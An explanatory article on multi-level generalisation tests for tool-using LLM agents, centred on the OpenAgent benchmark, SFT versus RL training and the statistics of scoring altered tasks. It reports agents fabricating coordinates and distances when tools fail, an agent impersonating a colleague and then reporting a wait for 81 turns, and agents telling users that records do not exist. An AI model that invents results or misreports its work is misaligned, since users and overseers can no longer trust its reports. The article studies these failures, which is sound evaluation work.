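# Testing how far LLM agents generalise, from changed wording to internalised principles

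## What a multi-level generalisation test is for

A large language model (LLM) agent works on a task over several steps, calling software tools and reading what they return. Developers usually train an agent on example tasks and then score it on new tasks of the same type. The new tasks tend to keep the same tools, formats and rules, so an agent with a high score may have learned how to solve the problem, or it may have picked up habits that work only while those stay the same. A multi-level generalisation test is meant to distinguish these two cases. Its designers take tasks that the agent already solves, change one part at a time, and sort the changes into levels by the ability each one tests.

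The most explicit scheme of this sort is OpenAgent (Lv, Wu and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026). Its agents use twelve simulated tools to answer questions about places in Beijing.

### A two-step task and four ways to break it

The agent has to find the telephone number of a place named "jzqkxdvp". The names are random strings, so no model can have seen the answer before. No tool turns a name directly into a number, so the agent has to call `search_map_coordinates`, which takes a name and returns a longitude and latitude, and then give those coordinates to `find_contact_at_coords`, which returns 00000878. A trained agent does this easily, but it can fail when something changes. The transcripts that Lv and colleagues printed, most of them from neighbouring tasks in the same sandbox, show four ways this can happen.

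Suppose the first tool is renamed `search_for_map_coordinates` but works as before. One agent, asked for the distance between two points, called the tool by its old name and got an error. It then made up coordinates for the second point and passed them to the distance tool.

A tool's error message can include advice. In one case, a distance tool replied that its "mode" setting now had to be 3. One agent repeated the call with mode set to 3. Another took the message to mean that the second point was now "the main point" and went to look up a telephone number.

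A test can also change a pricing rule. One task asks for a ticket's original price, given a tool that returns the discounted price. The adult discount factor was 0.5 in training, but the tool's description in the test gave it as 0.1. The tool returned 18.8, so the right answer was 188. The agent correctly wrote that the factor was 0.1, but then wrote 18.8 / 0.1 = 94 and put 188 in brackets after its answer. The figure of 94 comes from dividing by 0.2, the factor for child tickets. Lv and colleagues attribute the error to the old factor of 0.5, but that would give 37.6.

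Last, the task can become impossible. If `search_map_coordinates` breaks down and no other tool turns names into coordinates, the agent cannot find the phone number and should report that. When the distance tool failed and had no substitute, one agent said it had calculated a distance of 10343.2 metres. Another acknowledged that the tool was unavailable, then assumed "approximately 10000 meters" for the sake of the exercise.

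These are single transcripts, picked as illustrations. They establish that such failures happen and nothing about how often.

### The agent loop and the two ways of training

All four failures take place inside the same loop. The agent receives a request, q. At each step t it produces an action, aₜ, which is normally a tool call, and the environment returns an observation, oₜ: a result, an error, an empty value. Both go into the history, so that before step t the agent has

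hₜ = (q, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

and chooses its next action with probability π(aₜ | hₜ), where π, the policy, is the language model itself. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, trace this pattern to ReAct, a prompting method that alternates written reasoning with actions and observations.

The model sees a tool's schema, which consists of a name, a description and an argument format, but not its code. The first tool in the phone-number task is described as retrieving a place's coordinates from its exact name, and its only argument is that name, given as text. Because the tool's own name is only a label, an agent that reads the description can use the tool under an unfamiliar name, unless it has learned to produce the familiar one by reflex.

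The two dominant training methods reward different things. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example solutions token by token. It minimises the average of −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to demonstration y after prompt x. Reinforcement learning (RL) lets the model generate its own y and maximises the average reward r(x, y). *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the source of this notation, shows that SFT amounts to a special case of RL in which the reward is 1/π(y | x) if the output matches the demonstration exactly and zero otherwise. SFT therefore rewards only one exact string, including its tool names, whereas RL of the kind used in OpenAgent mostly rewards a correct final answer, however the agent reached it.

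OpenAgent's RL algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). *SENTINEL* (2026), a paper on training tool-using agents, explains that GRPO samples several attempts at each task and learns from the differences in their rewards. If five of eight attempts at the phone-number task end in the right number, training makes the calls in those five more likely and the calls in the other three less likely. If all eight get the same reward, the agent learns nothing from them.

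The training objectives don't guarantee that RL produces understanding and SFT produces parroting. If `search_map_coordinates` keeps its name throughout training, an RL agent that depends on the name earns as much reward as one that reads the description.

### Why an early error spreads

When an agent works in a loop, the output of each step is the input to the next. If the agent gets a coordinate wrong in step one, the phone lookup in step two returns the wrong number, even if the agent performs step two perfectly. On an ordinary question-and-answer benchmark, a wrong answer loses one point and doesn't affect the next question.

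Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, work out the simplest version. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and the agent never repairs a mistake, it completes a t-step task with probability pᵗ. Its success rate falls to s at about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. At 95% per step, the agent completes a two-step task 90% of the time, a six-step task (the longest in OpenAgent) 74% of the time, and a 14-step task less than half the time.

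Both assumptions are false in practice, and they are wrong in opposite directions. Agents sometimes repair their mistakes, but mistakes also make further mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues found this with a deliberately simple task, in which the model keeps a running sum of numbers it looks up in a list it is given. They planted errors in the model's record of its own earlier turns, and the more errors they planted, the worse the model did at a fixed later turn. Larger models were no less prone to this. "Thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, were largely unaffected, so the effect is less of a concern for today's strongest agents than for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the small non-thinking model on which OpenAgent's results are based.

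A model that learns by imitating only correct solutions trains on histories in which every earlier step was correct. Its examples therefore don't cover the situations that follow a mistake, which is how Jiang and colleagues explain compounding errors under SFT.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows how long an error can go uncorrected. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Wang and colleagues also examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against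 the error appeared before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on it. An LLM did the annotation, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between fault and failure is too large to be explained by labelling errors.

An agent may give a wrong final answer because it misread the request, misnamed a tool, ignored an error or got the arithmetic wrong, and the score is the same in each case. Changing one part of the task while holding the rest fixed gives testers a starting point for telling these causes apart.

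### Generalisation and memorised behaviour

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) informally defines generalisation as the ability to handle situations or tasks that differ from those already encountered. Behaviour is memorised when it depends on a feature of the training data that the task does not require, even if the agent recites nothing. The agent that kept calling `search_map_coordinates` after that name no longer existed was showing memorised behaviour, because finding a phone number requires coordinates but not a tool with that particular name.

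*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether each training method teaches a rule that carries over to variants or only the patterns of the training set. One of its experiments, described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), uses a card game in which the jack, queen and king all count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. A model will adjust if it has learned to apply whatever rule it is given, rather than just that a king counts as 10. As training went on, RL models got better at the changed game and SFT models got worse, although the SFT models kept improving at the original one. Lv and colleagues built OpenAgent partly because that study did not cover agents that use tools.

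Performance on the original game could not have distinguished the two kinds of model, because both rules give the same answers there. Calling behaviour memorised is a claim about what it depends on, and the only way to test that claim from outside the model is to change that factor and see whether the behaviour changes.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents*, offer what they call the first formal definition of generalisability for LLM agents. They define it as an agent's ability to perform consistently well across varied instructions, tasks, environments and domains, especially ones that differ from its fine-tuning data. They rank these four dimensions by difficulty, from a reworded request to a new field of work.

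The definition leaves a lot open, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge some of this in their survey. There is no agreed boundary between domains, so a household robot that moves objects indoors and one that also finds its way outdoors can both be described as having "household" generalisability. Zhang and colleagues propose a standard tree of domains and tasks, perhaps based on industrial classifications, but no such tree is in general use. An average score can also hide large differences between categories. One web agent in their survey scored 43.1% overall, but 61.3% on forum tasks and 14.6% on content management. They suggest reporting the spread across categories next to the average.

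The definition has two further gaps that seem more serious for this purpose. It measures novelty against the fine-tuning data, but the underlying model was also pretrained on an enormous amount of text, so a "new" domain may already be quite familiar. It also covers only how well an agent performs, not why, so an agent could meet it by memorising a great many variants.

### From degrees of noise to parts of the loop

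Chollet's 2019 paper, which predates LLM agents, set out four levels of generalisation. The lowest is no generalisation, as in a program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game. Local generalisation, or robustness, means handling new examples of a known task, such as telling cats from dogs in unseen photographs. Broad generalisation, or flexibility, means handling situations that the system's creators did not foresee, across a range of related tasks. Chollet's example is a robot that can walk into any kitchen and make coffee. Extreme generalisation, the highest level, means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with old ones.

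Chollet also distinguished situations that are new only to the system from those that are also new to its developers. This distinction matters for any published benchmark because developers who know that a test will rename tools can train on renamed tools. Success then counts as robustness to an expected disturbance.

*RoTBench* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applied a multi-level test to tool use. It took 105 user requests and altered the names and parameters of the tools at four levels: a few wrong characters (slight), reversed or random names (medium), names swapped between tools or extra required parameters (heavy), and a mixture of these. GPT-4's accuracy in choosing the right tool fell from 80.00% on clean names to 58.10% on the mixture, while human accuracy fell from 88.57% to 85.71%. Both GPT-4 and the benchmark are now dated. The main results cover only the first tool call, so they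 mainly measure how well a model reads tool schemas, and are of little use for judging the agent loop.

More noise did not reliably make the task harder. GPT-4 scored 77.14% with slight noise and 84.29% with medium noise, better than on clean names. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the GPT models' tendency to correct noise. Presumably the models correct the spelling of a slightly misspelt tool name, and the corrected name then matches no tool.

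Later benchmarks separate changes more carefully by where in the loop they occur. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, reused tasks from RoTBench and four other collections and tested 21 models with 22 kinds of change. Typos and rewording reduced accuracy by less than 5%, runtime errors such as timeouts by about 30%, and misleading information about the tools by about 40%. (They class typos under "observation", which they use for anything the agent reads. OpenAgent uses the word only for what comes back after an action.) *ToolRobustBench* (2026) also reports high scores on clean tasks and sharp drops after changes, especially changes to the tools' outputs.

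OpenAgent belongs to this later group. Lv and colleagues define four kinds of shift between training and testing. A query shift changes the user's request. An action shift changes the tools' names, their documented behaviour, or the dependencies between them. An observation shift changes what the tools return, for instance an error where training had only results. A domain shift changes all three together but keeps the structure of the problem, as when questions about addresses become questions about medical registration.

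They then arrange their tests in four levels, which they call tiers and order "from shallow to deep":

| Level | Kind of shift | Example | Ability the level aims to isolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Query, action | A reworded request, a renamed tool | Working out what the user wants and what each tool does from the present text, without familiar wording |
| Interaction | Observation | An error, an empty result, advice to use another tool | Letting feedback change the next action |
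| Reasoning | Action | A new price factor, a reversed order of tools | Deriving the answer and the order of calls from the rules now in force |
| Internalisation | Query, observation, domain | A task with no solution, a new subject area | Applying general lessons about problem-solving beyond particular tools |

The levels do not correspond one to one with the shifts. Renaming a tool and adding a new price factor are both edits to a tool schema, yet they sit two levels apart because the first only requires the agent to recognise a tool, while the second requires it to calculate differently. Interaction and internalisation tests can look even more alike. In one interaction test, the tool returns a message that it is unavailable now; in the corresponding internalisation test, the message is that it is not available. The tests differ in solvability, that is, whether the agent can still complete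 the task with its remaining tools and information. To pass both, the agent has to look for a substitute and recognise when there is none.

### Two meanings of "principle"

Lv and colleagues describe the top level as a test of whether an agent has learned "task-level principles". The word "principle" has two meanings in work on AI systems. A task-level principle is a general lesson about solving problems, such as stopping when no solution is available, or searching first, then selecting, then confirming. A normative principle is a stated value or norm of conduct, such as honesty, that should guide behaviour in situations that no rule covers.

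OpenAgent tests only task-level principles, not normative ones such as honesty. The two are easy to confuse because an agent that invents a distance of 10,000 metres looks dishonest, and Lv and colleagues warn that such agents may sacrifice truthfulness for helpfulness. But an agent may decline an impossible task only because it has learned that a certain kind of error message comes before a certain kind of closing sentence. To test a normative principle, researchers would have to give the agent a value, or train one into it, and then see whether that value guides its conduct where no specific instruction applies. OpenAgent's standing instructions to its agents contain a list of tools, a format for calls and answers, and a rule to make one call at a time, but no values.

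## Setting up the baseline, the altered tasks and the scores

A multi-level test follows a fixed order. Testers build an environment they control, keep the test's places and people out of the training data, and measure the trained agent on unaltered tasks. Then they make copies of the tasks that each differ in one respect, check that the copies are still solvable, and score the agent again. OpenAgent broadly follows this order, and its appendix is detailed enough for a reader to recompute the main results, some of which look quite different when recomputed.

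### The sandbox and its data

Lv and colleagues started from public records of places in Beijing, each listing a name, phone number, coordinates, district and category. They gave each place a random name and an arbitrary phone number so that agents couldn't answer from memory of their pretraining data, a known problem with public benchmarks. They also split the records into non-overlapping training and test databases, which prevents agents from reusing answers learned from the training questions.

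The twelve tools are small programs that read the database. Three convert one identifier of a place into another, in one direction only: name to coordinates, coordinates to phone number, and phone number to name. Six more return a place's district or category from any of these identifiers. One calculates the distance between two sets of coordinates, and two return the discounted adult and child ticket prices for a named place. Many tasks take several steps because the identifier conversions work in only one direction. For example, an agent that has a phone number and needs coordinates must first look up the name.

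For each question, Lv and colleagues picked a starting fact and a target answer, worked out the chain of tool calls linking them, and had a language model phrase the result as a natural request. This gave 6,050 training questions and 880 test questions, with chains of one to six calls and the same mix of lengths in both sets. Two-call chains make up 28.4% of the data, and nearly 40% of the questions need three calls or more. Prices are the subject of 34.1% of the questions, and distances of 28.4%.

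### What a sandbox leaves out

The reasons for simulating tools are mostly practical. ToolBench, an early benchmark, relied on 16,464 live web services, and *MultiVerse* (2026) reports that only 44.4% of them responded successfully in a later scan. *DynSTEER* (2026) lists other reasons to run tools locally, including changing formats, network delays and rate limits. If a live service changes between the baseline and the altered test, testers cannot separate the effect of that change from the effect of their own alteration. A local simulator can also replay the same fault exactly. *ToolMisuseBench* (2026) does this by specifying in advance which call will fail and how. Simulation can also save time. In *AgentCE-Bench*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) found that interaction with the environment took 34% and 41% of evaluation time on two well-known benchmarks, and they answer every tool call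 from static files instead.

But a simulated tool fails only in the ways its designers thought of. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, tested live commercial services from 27 vendors and found a failure that simulators built from documentation are bound to miss. One service searches for people by seniority and company size. A search for "vp" returned 28,417 people, while the same search for "vice_president" returned no results and no error. When the size range contained a hyphen instead of the expected comma, the service ignored the range and returned 160,884 people, exactly as many as with no range.

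Li and colleagues made 219 deliberately flawed calls. When the tool's schema listed the permitted values in a machine-checkable form, all 111 calls returned an explicit error. When the limits appeared only in the written description, 44 of 61 calls failed silently. Agents noticed these silent failures 12% of the time and never repaired them, and in 41% of cases they told the user that no such records existed. Li and colleagues are affiliated with Monid, the company whose gateway carried the calls, but they published a record of every call, so others can check the findings.

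To address this kind of objection, Lv and colleagues replaced the sandbox's distance tool with a driving-distance service from Amap, a Chinese mapping company, rebuilt the training and test data with its responses, and retrained both agents. They report that the RL agent again held up better when tools were renamed and when an error message suggested another tool, and that both agents still rarely reported that a task was impossible. This is decent evidence that the results do not depend on made-up distances.

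However, Lv and colleagues replaced only one of the twelve tools in the rerun and published the results as curves, without a table of scores. They did not repeat the tests with irrelevant text, changed prices, reversed tool order or a new subject area. At least some of the trouble was still artificial, since Amap would not send an agent to another tool in the sandbox. The rerun therefore provides little evidence about failures like the ignored size range.

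### Training the two agents

Both trained agents started from the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One went through 800 steps of SFT and the other through 280 steps of GRPO. Lv and colleagues gave both agents comparable computing budgets and trained them until their scores on unaltered tasks levelled off.

For every training question, the model under GRPO makes eight attempts and a program scores each one. No second model has to learn what a good answer looks like, which Henry (2026), in *Beyond Static Snapshots*, presents as the main attraction of such methods where answers can be checked. OpenAgent's reward is

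r = 0.8 × accuracy + 0.2 × format score,

where accuracy is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. In its usual form, GRPO then turns each reward into an advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group,

which sets how strongly training favours or discourages that attempt. Take again the case of five right attempts out of eight, all properly formatted. The five earn 1.0 and the other three 0.2, so the mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation 0.39. The right attempts get an advantage of about +0.77 and the wrong ones about −1.29.

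Two features of this set-up affect later results. Every training question has an answer, so a well-formatted statement that the distance cannot be calculated earns 0.2, no more than an invented distance. The RL agent also makes mistakes during training and receives basic error codes for them, whereas the SFT agent sees only demonstrations in which every call succeeds. If the RL agent does better on tests with errors, this may be partly because it has met errors before. A fairer test of the learning method would give both agents the same experience of errors in training.

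### The closed baseline

The closed baseline is an agent's score on unseen tasks whose tools, rules and formats match those of training. Lv and colleagues report each score on altered tasks with its ratio to this baseline, so dividing the score by the ratio gives the baseline. The untuned model answers 258 of the 880 questions correctly (29.32%), the SFT agent 724 (82.27%) and the RL agent 804 (91.36%).

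These figures already measure a narrow kind of generalisation, because every place in the test is new. They also limit what the altered tests can show, because the SFT agent fails 156 questions on the unaltered test, and those failures cannot count as evidence that it depends on familiar wording or tool names.

### Making copies that differ in one respect

A perturbation is a controlled change to one part of a task. For most of its tests, OpenAgent uses the same 880 questions and changes one thing, such as a tool's name or the wording of the request, so each altered question can be compared with its original.

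Changing only one thing in a task is hard. To test whether an agent switches to a substitute when a tool fails, testers have to add the substitute to its list of tools, which is a second change. Lv and colleagues therefore ran a control in which the substitute was available but nothing failed. The untuned model's score fell from 29.32% to between 22.50% and 25.80%, depending on the tool. The RL agent lost one to three points, and the SFT agent lost at most about one. Without the control, these losses would have counted as failures to recover from errors.

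The altered task must also remain solvable, unless it is meant to be impossible. A simple check is to write a reference solution and run it. *Agent Skills Under Change* (2026) describes a benchmark that does this and also tests its scorer on deliberately wrong solutions. On one set of tasks, the scorer caught all 48 wrong solutions and passed all 48 matching controls that had nothing wrong. Such checks are worthwhile for established tests too. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, and the agents' accuracy rose markedly when Rabanser and colleagues dropped those tasks.

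Altering a request can slightly change its meaning, as happened in OpenAgent's test with irrelevant text. A language model padded each request with pleasantries and background. In the example that Lv and colleagues print, the user originally gives a phone number and asks for the location of the place. In the padded version, the user still asks for the location but then explains this as "the place that this tel info is linked to", which could reasonably be read as a request for the place's name. An agent that answered with the name would lose the point, even though it had coped well with the padding.

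### Difference and retention

Two common ways to express a loss are the difference in percentage points between the altered score and the closed baseline, and retention, which is the altered score divided by the baseline. On the test with irrelevant text, the agent that lost the most percentage points was not the one with the lowest retention.

| Agent | Closed baseline | With irrelevant text | Difference (points) | Retention |
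|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 29.32% | 13.98% | −15.3 | 47.7% |
| SFT, 800 steps | 82.27% | 75.23% | −7.0 | 91.4% |
| RL, 280 steps | 91.36% | 61.02% | −30.3 | 66.8% |

The RL agent does worst by difference, losing twice as many points as the untuned model, but the untuned model does worst by retention because it loses more than half of its low baseline score. The rankings differ because a model that starts at 29% cannot lose more than 29 points, however fragile it is. Retention removes that limit but becomes unreliable when the baseline is low, since a few lucky or unlucky questions then shift the ratio considerably.

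Someone deciding whether to deploy an agent will care most about the altered score and the difference, which gives the number of extra failures, while someone studying how much of a skill survives will prefer retention. Both the difference and retention need the baseline reported alongside them. An agent can fail questions it solved before and solve others it missed, so retention, despite its name, is not the share of originally solved questions that the agent still solves. To get that share, testers have to compare the results question by question.

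The SFT agent does best here on both measures, although RL usually holds up better in OpenAgent's results. The ambiguity in the padded requests may be part of the reason. An agent that has learned to answer "location" questions with coordinates out of habit will be right, while one that reads the padded text closely may return a name. The RL agent made slightly fewer calls per question on the padded requests (2.56 against 2.68), which is consistent with stopping one step early but is weak evidence for it. Checking a sample of its wrong answers would settle the matter.

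### When retention exceeds 100%

Agents sometimes score higher on an altered test than on the original. After 200 steps of SFT, a half-trained agent answered 65.57% of ordinary requests and 84.66% of padded ones, a retention of 129%. It made 2.16 tool calls per question on ordinary requests and 2.98 on padded ones, while the fully trained agent made 2.88 on ordinary requests. Apparently the half-trained agent tended to stop too early, and the unfamiliar wording kept it from doing so. The high retention reflects a poor baseline, not unusual robustness.

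Retention can also exceed 100% by chance. When Lv and colleagues changed the adult discount, the RL agent's score rose from 91.36% to 92.27%, a gain of eight questions out of 880. Some changes also make the task easier, such as adding a tool that does two steps in one call.

Rabanser and colleagues avoid such figures by capping the ratio at 1. This keeps a lucky result from raising an agent's average, but it biases the average downward. If an alteration has no effect, chance will put the ratio above 1 about as often as below it. The cap reduces the high ratios to 1 and leaves the low ones unchanged, so the average comes out below 1, wrongly suggesting a loss. The cap also hides cases like the half-trained agent, where the high ratio is the clue that something is wrong with the baseline. Reporting the uncapped ratio with an error bar seems better.

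### Dilution

Padding affects all 880 requests. A changed price rule affects only questions about prices, yet OpenAgent reports both as scores over the full test set. If a share w of the questions depends on the thing that changed, and the others stay as they were, then

overall loss = w × loss on the affected questions.

With the adult discount changed, the SFT agent's score fell from 82.27% to 68.86%. It lost 13.4 points, or 118 questions, and retained 83.7% of its original score. If the test set has the same mix as the full dataset, only 34.1% of its questions, about 300, concern prices. If the whole loss fell on those questions, the agent's score on them dropped by about 39 points.

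The estimate of 39 points is probably still too low. It assumes that the whole loss fell on price questions, which is reasonable because nothing else changed, but it also counts questions about child tickets, which the adult discount does not affect. If half the price questions were about adult tickets, the loss on those would be 79 points. Lv and colleagues do not give the split in their text, so 39 is the safer figure.

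The correction changes how the tests compare. In the published scores, the new price rule lowers the SFT agent's score by 13.4 points, about twice the 7.0 points lost to irrelevant text. Per affected question, the drop is more than five times as large. Dilution also limits the drop that the test can show. An agent that got every price question wrong under the new rule would lose at most 34.1 points overall, and less if it had answered only some of them correctly before.

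The remedy is to report scores on the affected questions separately and use the rest as a control. *Agent Skills Under Change* describes a benchmark that does this, listing for each change the tasks it should affect and the tasks it should not. If scores on the second list also shift, the change had an unintended effect.

### Standard errors for 880 questions

Even an agent that never changes would score differently on another set of 880 questions of the same kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool and gives the standard error of a score s on n right-or-wrong questions as

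SE = √(s(1 − s)/n).

The standard error for the SFT agent's baseline is √(0.8227 × 0.1773/880), or 1.3 points. About 95% of the time, the score will lie within 1.96 standard errors, or 2.5 points, of the value for the whole pool. The margin is 1.9 points for the RL agent's baseline and 3.2 points for its score with irrelevant text. Lv and colleagues report no error bars, but by this measure the drops of 7 and 30 points with irrelevant text are far too large to be due to sampling error. The rise of 0.9 points under the new adult discount could easily be due to sampling error.

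The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but those in OpenAgent are not fully independent. They all draw on the same twelve tools, and many share the same chain of calls, so an agent that mishandles one chain will fail a whole group of questions. Miller calls such groups clusters and adds a correction for them. On one reading test, where many questions share a passage, the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one.

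The same caution applies to altered copies. Lv and colleagues ran many of their tests three times, each time with a different tool changed, but this does not give them 2,640 independent questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for rewordings by resampling each question together with all its variants. It also cites a 2026 finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

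Splitting the test into parts avoids dilution but makes each score less precise. With 300 price questions and a score near 50%, the margin of error is almost 6 points, which is still small enough to detect a 39-point loss. For much smaller subsets, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the usual formula for the margin at all, because the approximation behind it fails below a few hundred questions.

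### Why the questions should be compared in pairs

The baseline and altered scores come from the same questions, so a question's difficulty affects both. Treating the scores as unrelated discards this information. Miller's method is to take the difference on each question and then compute the standard error of those differences. It was meant for comparing two models, but it works just as well for one model on two versions of a question.

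With right-or-wrong scores, only the questions whose result changes matter. If b questions go from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, then

difference = (c − b)/n, SE = (1/n) × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n).

The RL agent gained eight questions, or 0.91 points, under the new adult discount. How reliable that gain is depends on how many questions changed in each direction. If eight questions went from wrong to right and none went the other way, the standard error is 0.32 points. The gain is almost three times that, so it would probably be real. If 30 questions improved and 22 got worse, the gain is the same, but the standard error is 0.82 points and the gain could easily be due to chance. Lv and colleagues published only totals, so readers cannot tell which of these happened, though a file with one line per question would let them check.

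In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) uses HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, as an example. To be significantly different, two models' scores must differ by about 11 points in an unpaired comparison, 8 in a paired one, and between 2 and 4 when pairing is combined with averaging over repeated answers. For tests with more than two agents, such as OpenAgent's three, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired method to any number of models on the same questions.

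### Repeated runs and pass^k

An agent may also give different answers to the same question on different days. Lv and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its next word, to zero. This removes the random choice of words, but the text can still vary because rounding in the hardware depends on details such as how many requests the server handles at once.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much agents' scores vary between repeated runs, using 60,000 attempts at 500 software repairs. They ran each version of their agents ten times, and the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then chose slightly different phrases. One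 run then searched a single file and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded.

They estimate that detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs per agent and a 1-point gain takes 36, while a single run may be enough for a 10-point gain. OpenAgent's tasks need about three tool calls on average, so its runs probably vary less than long programming sessions do. The larger drops it reports are reliable, but differences of one or two points between agents could be noise.

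Temperature zero can also distort the measured effect of an alteration because, as Miller points out, it can turn a partial chance of success into a score of 0 or 1. On a question with a one-word answer, for example, an alteration that lowers the model's chance of giving the right word from 55% to 45% cuts its score from 1 to 0, while one that lowers the chance from 95% to 55% leaves the score unchanged. Averaging several runs at the temperature people will use for the agent would show both changes in proportion to their size.

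Repeated runs also allow a stricter measure than average accuracy. If an agent solves task i in cᵢ of m runs, then over N tasks

pass^k = (1/N) × Σᵢ C(cᵢ, k)/C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. It estimates the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed. A task solved in four runs out of five contributes C(4, 3)/C(5, 3) = 4/10 to pass^3. The better-known pass@k estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and for the same task pass@3 is 1.

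Two agents with 80% accuracy can have very different pass^5 scores. An agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks scores 80%, while one with an 80% chance of solving each task scores 0.8⁵, or 33%. Bjarnason and colleagues report a real case in which average accuracy was 34.4%, pass@5 was 52.9% and pass^5 was only 15.5%. Newer models have the same problem. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 of them, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task and found that agents able to solve a task often did not solve it every time.

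An inconsistent agent will fail some altered questions that it would also have failed on a second try at the originals. The obvious control is to run the original questions twice and count how many results change. Only changes beyond that number can be due to the alteration. Such controls are still uncommon, and according to *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025), many benchmarks report a single run with no measure of uncertainty.

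### One training run per method

None of these methods addresses the main weakness in OpenAgent's comparison of SFT with RL, which is that Lv and colleagues report only one training run of each. Training also involves chance, in the order of the examples and, for RL, in the attempts the model happens to make. More test questions and test runs measure these two models more precisely, but they don't show how another model would turn out if someone repeated the same training.

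The effect of the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a run, varies a lot between studies. *MLToolBench* (2026) trained tool-using agents by RL with three seeds, and the final scores had a standard deviation of only 0.6 to 1.0 points on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three seeds of the same recipe gave accuracies 7.7 points apart, more than the effect of any change to the data or method that the study tested. That check took one extra training run and overturned five conclusions that had already been written down. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that an effect of RL training was positive for two seeds and negative for the third. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes that a single seed can support a claim about speed, but not a claim that RL raised accuracy by 2 points or that a method is stable.

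OpenAgent's checkpoints, the copies of the model saved during training, suggest that robustness can shift more than accuracy does. Between steps 400 and 600, the SFT agent's baseline score rose only from 80.80% to 81.59%, while its score with irrelevant text rose from 67.73% to 77.39%. The score with irrelevant text barely moved over the last 40 steps of RL. If 200 more training steps can change robustness that much with so little change in the baseline, a different seed might too.

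The RL agent's 9-point lead on the closed baseline is therefore weak evidence, at best, that its training method is better. The 23-point difference in how much the two agents' scores drop when irrelevant text is added is harder to attribute to a lucky seed, but it still comes from only one model per method. Running each method three times and reporting the spread alongside the mean would show much more clearly which differences are due to the method.

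## Testing perception with changed wording, tool names and call formats

Before its first call, an agent has only the user's request and the list of tools to go on. Perception tests reword one of these without changing the task, so the score should drop only if the agent relies on familiar strings rather than on what the text means. As long as the new wording means the same as the old, a drop should be easier to interpret here than at any other level, because the problem is no harder and nothing has gone wrong in the environment yet.

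### How OpenAgent changes the text

Apart from the test with irrelevant text, OpenAgent has six perception tests. In one, a language model reworded all 880 requests as casual, rhetorical or vague questions. For example, a plain instruction to calculate the distance between a labelled location and a labelled name became "Spatially, what's the meter gap between 116.534120,39.903650 and ovxfhwlk?"

Another changes the call format. The agent calls a tool by writing a short piece of JSON, a standard text format for structured data, which contains the tool's name and the values to pass to it. In training, the values go under the key `args`. In the test, the instructions tell the agent to use `arguments` instead. (The paper's main text describes the change in the opposite direction, but its transcripts show trained agents writing `args`.)

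The other four tests concern tool names. Lv and colleagues ran each test separately on the distance tool, the coordinate lookup tool, and the adult ticket price tool, which is named `get_adult_cost_by_name` in training. An insertion changes that name to `get_1_adult_cost_by_name`, and a paraphrase changes it to `fetch_grownup_price_using_name`. Another test replaces it with a meaningless random identifier, `Tool_r6t7`. The last test sets a trap by keeping the familiar name in the list but changing its description to say that the tool calculates only service fees. Ticket prices now come from `fetch_grownup_price_using_name`.

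*When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) documents a similar trap in real software, GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (a common standard for connecting agents to tools). Versions 1.3 and 1.4 of the server both accept a `create_repository` call that gives only a name, but version 1.3 creates a public repository and version 1.4 creates a private one.

### Tool error rate

Accuracy depends only on the final answer, so Lv and colleagues also report the tool error rate:

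TER = number of invalid calls / total number of calls.

If one of an agent's three calls uses a name that no longer exists, its invalid-call rate is 33%. This rate helps explain why a score fell, because an agent that keeps using an old name will make many invalid calls.

The rate doesn't measure how often calls are valid but wrong. In the trap, the forbidden price tool still runs, so Lv and colleagues count calls to it separately. A correct call also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In a transcript they present as a success with random identifiers, the agent says it is looking for the original adult price, calls `Tool_r6t7` correctly, receives a discounted price of 41.5 and answers 41.5. The discount factor was 0.5, so if the user wanted the original price, the answer should have been 83.

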